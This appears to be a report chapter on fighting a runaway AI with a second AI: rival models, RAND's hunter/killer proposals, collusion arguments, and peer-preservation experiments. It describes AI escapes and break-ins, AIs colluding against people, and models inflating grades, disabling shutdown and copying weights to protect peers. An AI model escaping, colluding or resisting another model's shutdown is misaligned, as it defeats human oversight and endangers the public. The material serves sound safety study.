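The gap varies by skill. For hacking, which is probably the most relevant skill in a fight between AIs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a smaller gap for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as the best models released four months before it. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible, because a model can match what the leaders could do four months ago and still be far behind what they can do today, particularly if they have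 just made a big advance.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how far behind an open model would be in an emergency.

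Estimates for a single model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can differ widely. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open-weight models on a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis measure. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. Yet Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, as the United States restricts their developers' access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on the outputs of American models. The table above gives very different results for a lag of two months and a lag of nine.

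All these comparisons leave out unreleased systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz describes one such Anthropic system, called Model 2. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text after their initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes a further gap on this measure between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

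A runaway AI could easily be one of these internal systems, as the research model that broke into Hugging Face was. An outsider with only public models would then be further behind than the published figures indicate. A rival developer may have an unreleased system of its own. The gap that matters most for this safeguard is therefore the one between companies' best internal models, but nobody has published a comparison of them.

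### From scores to power

Two developers with equally good models can have very unequal power. If one has ten times as many computers, it can run ten times as many copies, or let each copy work on a problem for longer. Benchmark scores don't measure this difference in computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download it can't run it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

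The same requirement limits a runaway. If its weights are as large as Kimi K3's, it can't hide on ordinary home computers. It has to steal or rent space on data-centre hardware, where someone may notice the load or the bill. Its developer still has the computers it used before the escape. A counter-system with a slightly weaker model might therefore win by running many more copies and letting them reason for longer, unless the runaway has already secured a large supply of computing power.

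A model that is behind its rivals can still be strong enough to attack or defend computer systems. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which lagged by six to seven months in hacking, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A runaway with that ability could do serious harm even if several rivals were more capable, and a defender could use the same model to find out which fixes were most urgent.

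None of this helps a defender who can't get access to the stronger system. For that defender, the relevant gap is between the runaway and the best model the defender can run at the time. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 because safety filters on better models blocked its requests. Governments can also limit access. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July 2026 that Washington's unpredictable approach to granting access to advanced American models was driving users towards Chinese ones.

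## Choosing between a copy, a rival's model and a specialised program

If people have noticed the escape, know whose system it is and have AI of roughly equal strength available, they still have to decide what to send after it. The developer can run a copy of the runaway at once, because it still has the weights. Another developer can lend its own model. Or someone can write a program that only hunts the runaway and may be far less intelligent than either model.

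A copy is the natural choice when time is short. It is as capable as the original was on the day of the escape, it runs on computers the developer already has, and nobody has to negotiate with a competitor. But whatever is wrong with the original is probably wrong with the copy too. If they have the same goals, the copy might help the runaway instead of stopping it. Even a loyal copy would have the same blind spots. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when Anthropic reran its break-in, so a copy assigned to judge the original might have seen nothing wrong. The runaway also has its own weights, so it can privately test on itself any trick it might use on the copy.

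The developer could alter the copy first, with new instructions or retraining. New instructions take minutes to write but may not be able to fix the fault. Retraining takes longer, and the developer has to know what to correct. Its diagnosis may be wrong, as Anthropic's first diagnosis of its 2026 break-ins was.

A copy may be more useful in a sealed laboratory than on the internet. Because it behaves like the original, responders can predict the runaway's actions by putting the copy in its position and watching where it looks for computers and what it tries when something blocks it. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 were an experiment of this kind. A copy that never leaves the laboratory also can't join the runaway. But the predictions would get worse with time. Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI running on many computers can pool what all its copies learn. A runaway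 with thousands of copies would soon know a great deal that the laboratory copy didn't.

A rival's model should fail in different ways because it comes from different engineers and a different training process, but the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they found different weaknesses. In 2026, however, models from four developers all broke into real organisations during tests, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A rival's model therefore offers some protection against a flaw specific to the runaway, such as an odd goal it picked up in training. It offers less protection against a general tendency to ignore limits during hacking tasks, which matters because hunting a runaway is a hacking task.

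The rival may also be too weak, since the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### LeCun's specialist

People who distrust both options might prefer a specialised program to a general AI. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, made the best-known case for this in a Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces in full. He noted that machines were already superhuman at narrow tasks, since a $30 toy could beat most people at chess. If someone built a malevolent general AI, he wrote, others could build a narrow AI whose only skill and purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with the same computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it could use all of them for the fight,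 while the general AI would need some for taking over the world.

LeCun put the whole post between tags that read "not being really serious". Muehlhauser, who had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, assumed the narrow AI was the joke and did not reply to that part. But LeCun returned to the idea in earnest in a 2019 Facebook debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others. He described defensive AI systems that would resemble a police force more than an army, with authority over AI systems but not over people.

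Suppose the runaway AI and the specialist each have 100 units of computing power. If the runaway uses 80 on taking over the world and 20 on defending itself, while the specialist uses all 100 to attack it, the specialist has five times as much power in the fight. It wins unless a unit of defence is worth more than five units of attack. But the runaway can postpone its other plans and use all 100 units on survival, and it has good reason to, because it can't achieve anything once someone has deleted it. The advantage LeCun described then disappears, and the outcome depends on whether a specialist gets more out of each unit than a generalist does.

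A specialised program beats a general AI at chess, but chess has fixed rules and a fixed board. A runaway AI could pay or deceive people to get their help, move to a kind of hardware the program's designers hadn't thought of, or target the program's operators. A program specialised for a narrower contest may have no way to respond.

The word "narrow" also has two meanings. A program with narrow abilities is fairly safe, but a clever opponent can outwit it. A program with a narrow purpose can have very broad abilities. It might then beat a runaway AI, but it would itself be a powerful AI pursuing a goal single-mindedly. Bengio gives the example of a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems. It might work out that it needs more data and experience to do the job well, and come to treat people as obstacles. This military AI is very similar to LeCun's specialised program. LeCun's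 argument needs a program as safe as one with narrow abilities and as strong as one with broad abilities and a narrow purpose, and it is hard to see how one program could be both.

Muehlhauser's own objection was to the word "malevolent". He knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI; the usual worry is that an AI pursuing some ordinary goal will do harm along the way. He quoted Russell's explanation that a system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. This matters for the choice of counter-system, because a well-meaning team could build the specialist without much fear only if dangerous AI requires a malicious builder. If it can come from honest mistakes, that team can make them too, especially in a hurry. LeCun has stuck to his premise. A comment under *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*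 quotes him as writing that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over. The 2026 break-ins make this harder to believe, because nobody had designed those models to attack real companies.

### Programs that hunted programs

Programmers have sent one program through a network to remove another, though both were far simpler than an AI. In 1971, Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American research company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a teasing message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and then wrote Reaper, which moved across the same network deleting Creeper. Reaper worked, but its job was very easy because the network was tiny, the people running it knew one another, and Creeper did nothing to protect itself.

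The release of Welchia went much less smoothly. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had issued a patch for a month earlier. About a week later, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to remove itself the following year. Welchia cleaned many computers, but it searched for new ones so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks, and it restarted machines without asking their owners. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September, it knocked out the system that the State Department used to check visa applicants.

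Welchia did more or less what its author designed it to do, so the harm came from how it spread rather than from disloyalty. A program that searches a network for its target has to look inside many computers the target never reached, and small side effects on each one add up. Blaster was also an easy target because, unlike a runaway AI, it couldn't change its behaviour to avoid removal.

### RAND's vermin and hunters

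Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what an AI version of Welchia might look like. He examined two kinds of AI tool and two cruder measures that the United States might use, alone and at short notice, against a runaway AI that had spread around the world and threatened human well-being on a huge scale.

Vermeer credits his colleague Edward Geist with the idea of "digital vermin", which would spread to the same computers as the runaway AI and use up the processing power it needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the runaway's copies and delete them. Vermeer classes both as tools, meaning narrow models with little or no autonomy. That description doesn't fit very well, because the vermin would have to break into computers and rewrite themselves to keep up with the runaway, and the hunter would have to defeat an opponent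 that adapts.

Both need advanced hacking ability. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume this ability would exist, because the runaway AI would presumably already have it. He is less sure that vermin could adapt fast enough to survive against a very capable runaway. Ideally the vermin would have an off switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the runaway might find the switch and use it.

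The hunter has to be strong enough to win and must also stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to have both, because an AI that has to respect limits may lose to one that doesn't. Adding another AI to supervise the hunter could make it safer, but might also hold it back too much. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that is exceptionally good at breaking into networks, provide some evidence for his suspicion. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

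People can give the hunter whole data centres, and Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on it. This is a better argument than LeCun's because it relies on the runaway having fewer resources than the hunter, rather than on the runaway wasting them. People can help limit the runaway's resources by guarding data centres.

Vermeer concludes that the AI tools look more likely to work than the alternatives, but calls them "highly speculative", so their ranking partly reflects how weak the alternatives are.

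One alternative is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to stop the main network operators from passing traffic to one another, but most of them are probably based abroad. It could also try to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the core of that directory are American and the others are in friendly countries. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the runaway AI. People would then have to track it down without the internet and many of the services they depend on.

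The other is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them. The pulses would probably damage the power grid badly, but nobody knows how much they would damage computers inside buildings, and a data centre's walls might protect the machines that mattered most. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. If the runaway AI had backups or shielded robots, it might recover before people did.

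Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the methods, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to stop whatever survives from spreading, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The AI tools come before the shutdown for a practical reason: a hunter that travels over the internet can't move after it. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre, but thinks they would probably be better wherever people know where the runaway is. His main advice is to prevent such a crisis, and to make plans with other countries before one starts.

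### How long a hunt takes

Whatever people send after the runaway, the outcome depends on whether it removes copies faster than the runaway makes them. If copies grow at a daily rate *g* and the counter-system removes them at a daily rate *r*, with both rates compounding continuously, the number after *t* days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((*g* − *r*)*t*).

If a runaway AI has 10,000 copies, and their number grows at 10% a day while a counter-system removes 20% a day, the total shrinks at a net 10% a day and reaches one copy after ln(10,000) / 0.1, or about 92 days. If the counter-system removes only 5% a day, the total grows at a net 5% a day and reaches about a million copies in the same 92 days.

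A late start makes the hunt longer. If the runaway spreads for 30 days before the hunt begins, there are about 200,000 copies by then and the hunt takes 122 days. Google learned of Gemini's break-ins after about two months, so a 30-day delay is not pessimistic. In practice, a shortage of suitable computers would eventually slow the growth, particularly for a large model.

Digital vermin and an internet shutdown would reduce the growth rate, while a hunter would raise the removal rate. Cutting growth from 10% to 2% a day shortens the original hunt from 92 days to 51. To save the same time through removal alone, the counter-system would have to remove 28% a day instead of 20%. Ordinary security patches also reduce growth, and they don't require anyone to release a second AI.

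The formula's biggest weakness is that it treats all copies as equally easy to find. Suppose that 100 of the original 10,000 are on computers where the counter-system removes only 5% a day. The total falls for about five weeks, to fewer than 900, and the hunt seems to be succeeding. The total then starts to rise, and by day 92, when the formula would leave a single copy, the hidden group has grown to 10,000. Responders would need to track the copies that were hardest to remove, because the total could fall while those copies multiplied. The runaway could also start again from a single surviving copy or a stored file of weights that nobody is running.

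### Attack and defence

Both rates depend on the offence-defence balance. Easier hacking raises both, so it does not necessarily favour the runaway. The runaway has to break into computers to spread, but the counter-system has to break into the computers the runaway already holds. The runaway can, however, close the hole it came in through, as the Welchia worm did by installing Microsoft's patch. In proposing AI tools, Vermeer assumes that the runaway has not done this everywhere.

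AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of how well AI can attack Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a weakness for the models to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. No person helped them. A model had first completed an earlier AISI test, on a small and weakly defended network, only in April.

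The attacks were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives their median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. A runaway AI using stolen computers wouldn't have to pay that cost.

There are good reasons not to read too much into this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. The goal was narrow, and the network had no cloud services or real users. Most importantly, the network ran automated security software but had no human or AI responders to spot the intruder and remove it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof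 that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The test does help with choosing a counter-system. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time at a task that its successors always completed. A rival's model that is only slightly behind on general benchmarks could be useless at a task the runaway does well, so it would be sensible to test it on realistic tasks before relying on it.

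The result is also some evidence against LeCun's view. Both successful models are general-purpose language models. They won by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, drawing on several fields of computing. The specialised security software on the network never stopped them. This was not the contest LeCun imagined, because that software did not have equal computing power and was not built solely to destroy the intruder. Still, in 2026 the best systems for this kind of fight are generalists. Specialised software is better suited to simple, repetitive work, such as the automatic checks that caught Mythos 5's package at PyPI.

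Defenders also find it harder than attackers to hand their work over to AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official. An attacker's AI gets a signal of success when it breaks in, but a defender's AI often gets no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive move can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

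Requiring human approval would seriously handicap a counter-system, because it would slow the removal of copies while the runaway could go on spreading without anyone's permission. Removing the approval step would make the counter-system faster but risk a repeat of Welchia. Chismon's agency suggests judging any automated defence by its reach, its impact, how critical the affected systems are, how predictable it is and whether people can reverse it. A counter-system acting without approval on computers all over the world would do badly on nearly all of these.

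Attackers may not be winning in practice. Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months before September 2026, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. A defender can use AI to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. This works best before an escape, when there is time to test the fix. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which proposes designing safeguards that could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Such safeguards, if they are possible, would also protect people from a hostile state or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power, which a counter-system aimed at one runaway would not do.

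Outside computer networks, the balance between attack and defence may be worse for the defender. One capable group could be enough to design and release a dangerous virus, while protecting everyone from it means making and distributing vaccines around the world. A counter-system could delete every copy of the runaway and still be too late to stop the virus from spreading. The 92-day hunt in the example above succeeds only if the runaway does nothing irreversible before it ends.

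### Laboratories for defence

All this favours having a counter-system ready in advance, and Britain has started on something like one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* describes a plan from July 2026 for "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses in important networks and "blue" ones that defend them. The agents would share information about attacks as they happened, but each organisation would keep control of its own agents. The NCSC admits that the project faces significant difficulties and can't work without help from the leading AI developers. The plan also covers hackers of every kind and makes no special provision for a runaway AI.

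Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, proposes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) a network of laboratories in several democracies whose single mission would be to defend humanity against runaway AI. They would be independent non-profit organisations, funded mostly by governments, and an umbrella body would coordinate them and set safety standards. He doesn't want companies to do the job, because investors would push them to cut corners on safety and keep discoveries to themselves. He also doesn't want a single government in charge, because it might use the technology to dominate other countries or its own people. The laboratories' rules would forbid them from seeking military or economic dominance.

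The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret from the public, so that neither criminals nor a runaway AI could study them, but would share their progress with one another. If one laboratory accidentally produced a runaway AI, the others would have AI at least as capable to oppose it. Bengio accepts that nobody yet knows how to build an AI guaranteed to be safe, and that a defensive AI could itself escape control. He still supports the broader idea, and *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) argues that the world should manage transformative AI as a global public good.

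Under the proposal, a public laboratory could have a strong model tested and ready for defenders, so that a company's safety filters wouldn't get in the way of a victim like Hugging Face, as they did in the 2026 responses. Several laboratories would also give responders a choice of models. But if the laboratories share everything, their models may develop the same faults, and a different model is useful largely because it fails differently. The laboratories would do better to share warnings and test results freely but train their models in different ways.

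A harder problem for the laboratories is keeping up with the runaway AI. It could be a developer's unreleased model, as it was at Hugging Face. Bengio expected runaways to come mainly from the latest published research, which a secret programme could hope to stay ahead of. To match an unreleased model, the laboratories would need about as much computing power as the largest companies, or an agreement that gave them access to those companies' unreleased models before anything went wrong.

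## Whether the second AI would take the human side

A counter-system strong enough to defeat a runaway AI is also strong enough to help it. The runaway may have more to gain from offering the counter-system a deal than from fighting it, and the people who launched the counter-system might not find out about a deal until the attempt to stop the runaway had failed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect such offers to succeed. They explain why in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* and *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, two parts of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

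### The case for collusion

The hope they attack is a reasonable one. AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably have goals that conflict with each other's too. As *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the idea before arguing against it, people could then arrange matters so that each AI gains by betraying the rest. The argument that this would fail has five premises:

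1. Several AIs of similar ability exist, and none of them cares about people.
2. Together they could take what people own, and people could not stop them.
3. Each AI would get more from a share of the proceeds than from fighting the others or working for people.
4. The AIs can make a deal with one another that each can rely on.
5. People can't join the deal, and the AIs have no need to include them.

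If all five premises hold, the AIs divide the world between them and people get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't committed to the first premise. They say it is hard to predict whether there will be several comparable AIs. If there is only one, it has no rival to make a deal with.

The third premise doesn't require the AIs to have similar goals. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants postage stamps would both rather have half the world's factories than be switched off. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to trade. A counter-system that cares only about resources should join the runaway if

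*k* × *p* × *s* > *w*,

where *p* is the chance that the two of them win, *s* is the share the runaway has promised, *k* is the chance that it keeps its promise, and *w* is the share people would pay for loyalty. This assumes that losing means deletion. If the runaway offers half the world and always keeps its word, and people offer 1%, the counter-system should switch sides for anything above a 2% chance of winning. If people offer 10%, it needs a 20% chance. If the runaway would also keep its word only a quarter of the time, it needs an 80% chance. So a lot depends on whether AIs can trust one another, which is the fourth premise.

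Yudkowsky and Soares suggest three ways rival AIs could cooperate. They might inspect each other's minds to check that they are honest. They might redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. Or two of them might jointly supervise the building of a third AI that represents both. Neither would then have to trust the other, because both could check the result.

According to the fifth premise, people could do none of this. They aren't skilled enough to design a trustworthy mind themselves, or to tell an honest proposal from one that will cheat them. Robbing people also wouldn't give an AI a bad reputation among other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking eggs from a hen, which doesn't make anyone think the farmer is a thief.

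Paying AIs to inform on each other wouldn't solve the problem for long. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths, with a treasure chest to reward anyone who reports a plot. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect misaligned AIs to be most tempted to take over when people are about to get an aligned superintelligence, because the AIs would never have another chance. Successfully hunting down a runaway AI might create a weaker form of the same pressure, because people would then have practice at destroying AIs and a good reason to put tighter limits on the one that had helped them.

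The argument is strongest for superintelligences, and the fourth premise looks much weaker for the young AI of the escape scenario. An AI needs another AI's weights to inspect its mind. A runaway that handed over its weights would give its pursuers something to study, and a counter-system would have to steal its own weights from its developer before it could share them in return. Researchers can't yet tell from a model's weights whether it will keep a promise, and a young AI may be no better at it.

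Copies of the runaway are an exception, because it can test an offer on itself before making it. Copies may also help it without a deal. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in helped one another without anyone telling them to.

### Making collusion harder

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion between AIs by controlling the circumstances. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of this table applies them to the hunt for a runaway AI.

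| | Easier | Harder | In a hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Perhaps only two |
| Effect of one refusal | The rest can still succeed | The plot fails | One disloyal hunter may be enough |
| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | High for a copy, lower for a rival's model |
| Communication | Free | Through a few controlled channels | The runaway can contact anything online |
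| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | One-off, and hard to observe | Weeks of visible moves |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Yes | No | Mostly yes |

By these criteria, a hunt across the internet is close to the worst case. Drexler instead had in mind a set of question-answering systems whose inputs people control. Some would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and further systems would monitor the work. A deception would fail if a single critic exposed it. The systems would find it hard to build up cooperation if they were fixed models that remembered nothing from one problem to the next.

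For part of a hunt, responders could have models from several developers study the evidence on separate, disconnected computers, with each model reporting to people before seeing what the others had found. This would slow the hunt, and the agents that act on the internet would still be exposed to offers from the runaway. But those agents wouldn't decide what to do or judge whether it had worked.

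Yudkowsky and Soares object that schemes like this are just complicated enough to hide the point where they fail. The monitors have to be clever enough to understand every trick but not clever enough to betray people. This problem is serious for a single monitor but less so for a group in which one honest member is enough, unless all the members have the same fault.

The two sides also mean different things by advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares picture agents that pursue lasting goals. Drexler thinks people can have very high intelligence without putting it in such an agent, and a system that only answers the question it is given has little use for a share of the world. The 2026 incidents favour Yudkowsky and Soares on one practical question, whether people can keep AIs apart. OpenAI's models used its internal server as a meeting place for weeks, which OpenAI had not intended.

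### A counter-system that is loyal

The collusion argument doesn't apply to an AI that cares about people, because its first premise rules out such an AI. An aligned counter-system would refuse any share of the world that it could get only by harming people. It could also report the offer, which might help people find the AI that made it. A runaway AI doesn't prove that aligned AI is impossible, because a careless developer might have built the runaway while a more careful one has a loyal system ready.

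If AIs do learn to read one another's minds, an aligned one could do it on people's behalf. This would undermine the fifth premise, because people would have to judge only the AI that represented them instead of every AI, though even that would be difficult.

Suppose that 80% of candidate counter-systems are loyal, that every loyal one passes its tests, and that half of the disloyal ones pass too. About 89% of those that pass are loyal. If people use three of them and their loyalties are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is loyal, but only a 70% chance that all three are. So it makes sense to use many systems to check a claim, since one honest answer can expose a lie, but few to hunt the runaway AI, since one disloyal system with access to a data centre could do great harm. Independence is an optimistic assumption, given how similar the 2026 break-ins were.

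### Fleeing to a rival

Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that rival AIs could protect people even if none of them is loyal. He imagines several equally strong superintelligences, each controlling its own territory. They care nothing for people and no government can punish them, but they want something that people produce, such as zinc for an AI that makes paperclips.

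In each period, the local AI can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or "skim" (steal little enough that people stay). People see what it has done and can stay, try to punish it, or move part of their production to a rival's territory. They never try punishment because it never works. If the AI steals everything, they leave for good.

The AI gets the most from stealing everything, less from skimming, less again once people have left, and least from paying. People do best when the AI pays. They lose less from skimming than from living under the rival, and most from staying to be robbed, so they put up with skimming but flee from theft. Let *S* be the AI's income in the period when it steals everything, *T* its income from skimming, and *s* its income in each period after people leave. Its patience is *δ*, the value it puts today on one unit of income next period. It skims if

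*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If the AI gets 100 from stealing, 40 from skimming, and 10 after people leave, it skims as long as *δ* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. The threat to leave is weaker if people can take only a little of their production with them. If the AI still gets 35 after they go, it skims only if *δ* is at least 0.92.

Thompson doesn't try to show that the AIs wouldn't collude. He lists collusion among the cases in which people have nowhere to go. In those cases, he argues, a patient AI would still tax people instead of ruining them, because ruined people produce less, and the condition for restraint has the same form as before. If the AI had only one chance to take anything, people could produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance. Thompson is mainly arguing against the belief that a powerful misaligned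 AI must destroy humanity, and he accepts that people would be worse off under a single AI than under competing ones.

The model also treats the rival's behavior as fixed. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less than everything, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, and doesn't work out what it would choose if people arrived in large numbers. If the rival were impatient, people who fled to it could lose everything again.

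A bigger problem is the assumption that the AI will keep wanting what people make. Thompson points out that even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave the zinc to them and spend its time on harder work. But people take up land and energy that the AI could use directly. Suppose it replaced them with machines, and its income after the theft was 50 instead of 10. That is more than the 40 it got from skimming, so it would steal no matter how patient it was.

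Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but a runaway that people are hunting may not survive long. If its *δ* would otherwise be 0.95 but it has only a 60% chance of surviving each period, its effective *δ* is 0.57, which is below the 0.67 it needs to show restraint. Hunting it therefore gives it a reason to take everything at once. Thompson similarly thinks that proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future could backfire by making powerful ones more destructive.

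The model fits a settled world of AI powers better than the first weeks after an AI escapes. People can't move away from a runaway AI that is spreading through the internet, and a rival AI has to fight it, which demands much more than offering people somewhere else to go.

### Models that protect other models

The arguments so far are about AIs more capable than any that exist. Experiments on current models can answer the simpler question of whether a model will do a job that leads to another model's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In each test, the model worked for a fictional company and had a routine task that, done honestly, would lead to the shutdown or deletion of another AI agent, its "peer". In one test, it had to grade the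 peer's financial results, which deserved a C, and a C meant shutdown. In another, it had to clear a server that held the peer's weights.

The model also had a record of its past dealings with the peer, usually a summary of 47 rounds of games that test trust. The peer's trust score was 9.5 out of 10 in the cooperative version, 5.2 in the mixed and 2.1 in the uncooperative. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer. The researchers counted how often the model inflated the peer's score, disabled the shutdown setting, behaved differently when nobody seemed to be watching, or copied the peer's weights to another server.

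All eight models protected the peer in some of these ways, at rates of up to 99%. The rates depended heavily on the peer's record. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a summary of the study, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown mechanism about 15% of the time for an uncooperative peer and almost every time for a cooperative one.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, repeated the tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and peer. The main pattern, that models do more for peers with a better record, held up in most of the tests. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model with the same set-up,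 possibly because Google had updated the model in the meantime. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size, and the striking figures for Gemini 3 Flash are among the least reliable.

One criticism of such experiments is that the prompt may cause the behaviour. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) mentions Google DeepMind research that raised this doubt about earlier findings of models resisting their own shutdown. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research at Berkeley, replied that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer. But it did tell models to make a plan, keep working and not wait for permission, which might encourage them to act on their own. The team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, included a version without those instructions. It also reproduced the behaviour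 in two ordinary programming tools, Gemini CLI and OpenCode.

In the standard tests, the peer came from the model's own family, so Gemini was protecting another Gemini. A rival's counter-system would be acting against another developer's model. The follow-up therefore paired Gemini and Claude models with four kinds of peer: one from the same family, one from the other company, one based on Meta's Llama, and an invented model called Alpha. The replication gives an indirect reason to expect that models would also protect peers from other developers. When it replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. A model that will bend the rules for a human colleague is unlikely to treat an AI colleague very differently because another company built it.

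This also suggests that the behaviour isn't solidarity among machines. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, mentions two other possible explanations, that models learned loyalty from human writing or that their safety training taught them to treat deletion as a kind of harm. Either is very different from the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since the models got nothing in return. That is worrying because a runaway wouldn't need to offer a counter-system anything. But the same tendency might lead the counter-system to protect the runaway's victims.

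The peers in these tests had also done nothing worse than perform badly or sit on a server that was due to close. A test in which the peer was attacking people and the model was assigned to stop it would be a better guide to how a model would act against a runaway AI. The closest test in the follow-up gave a model room to save either the peer's weights or a human partner's important files. The peer and the human had the same trust score. Some models avoided the choice by moving company files to make room for both. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete a large archive of customer records.

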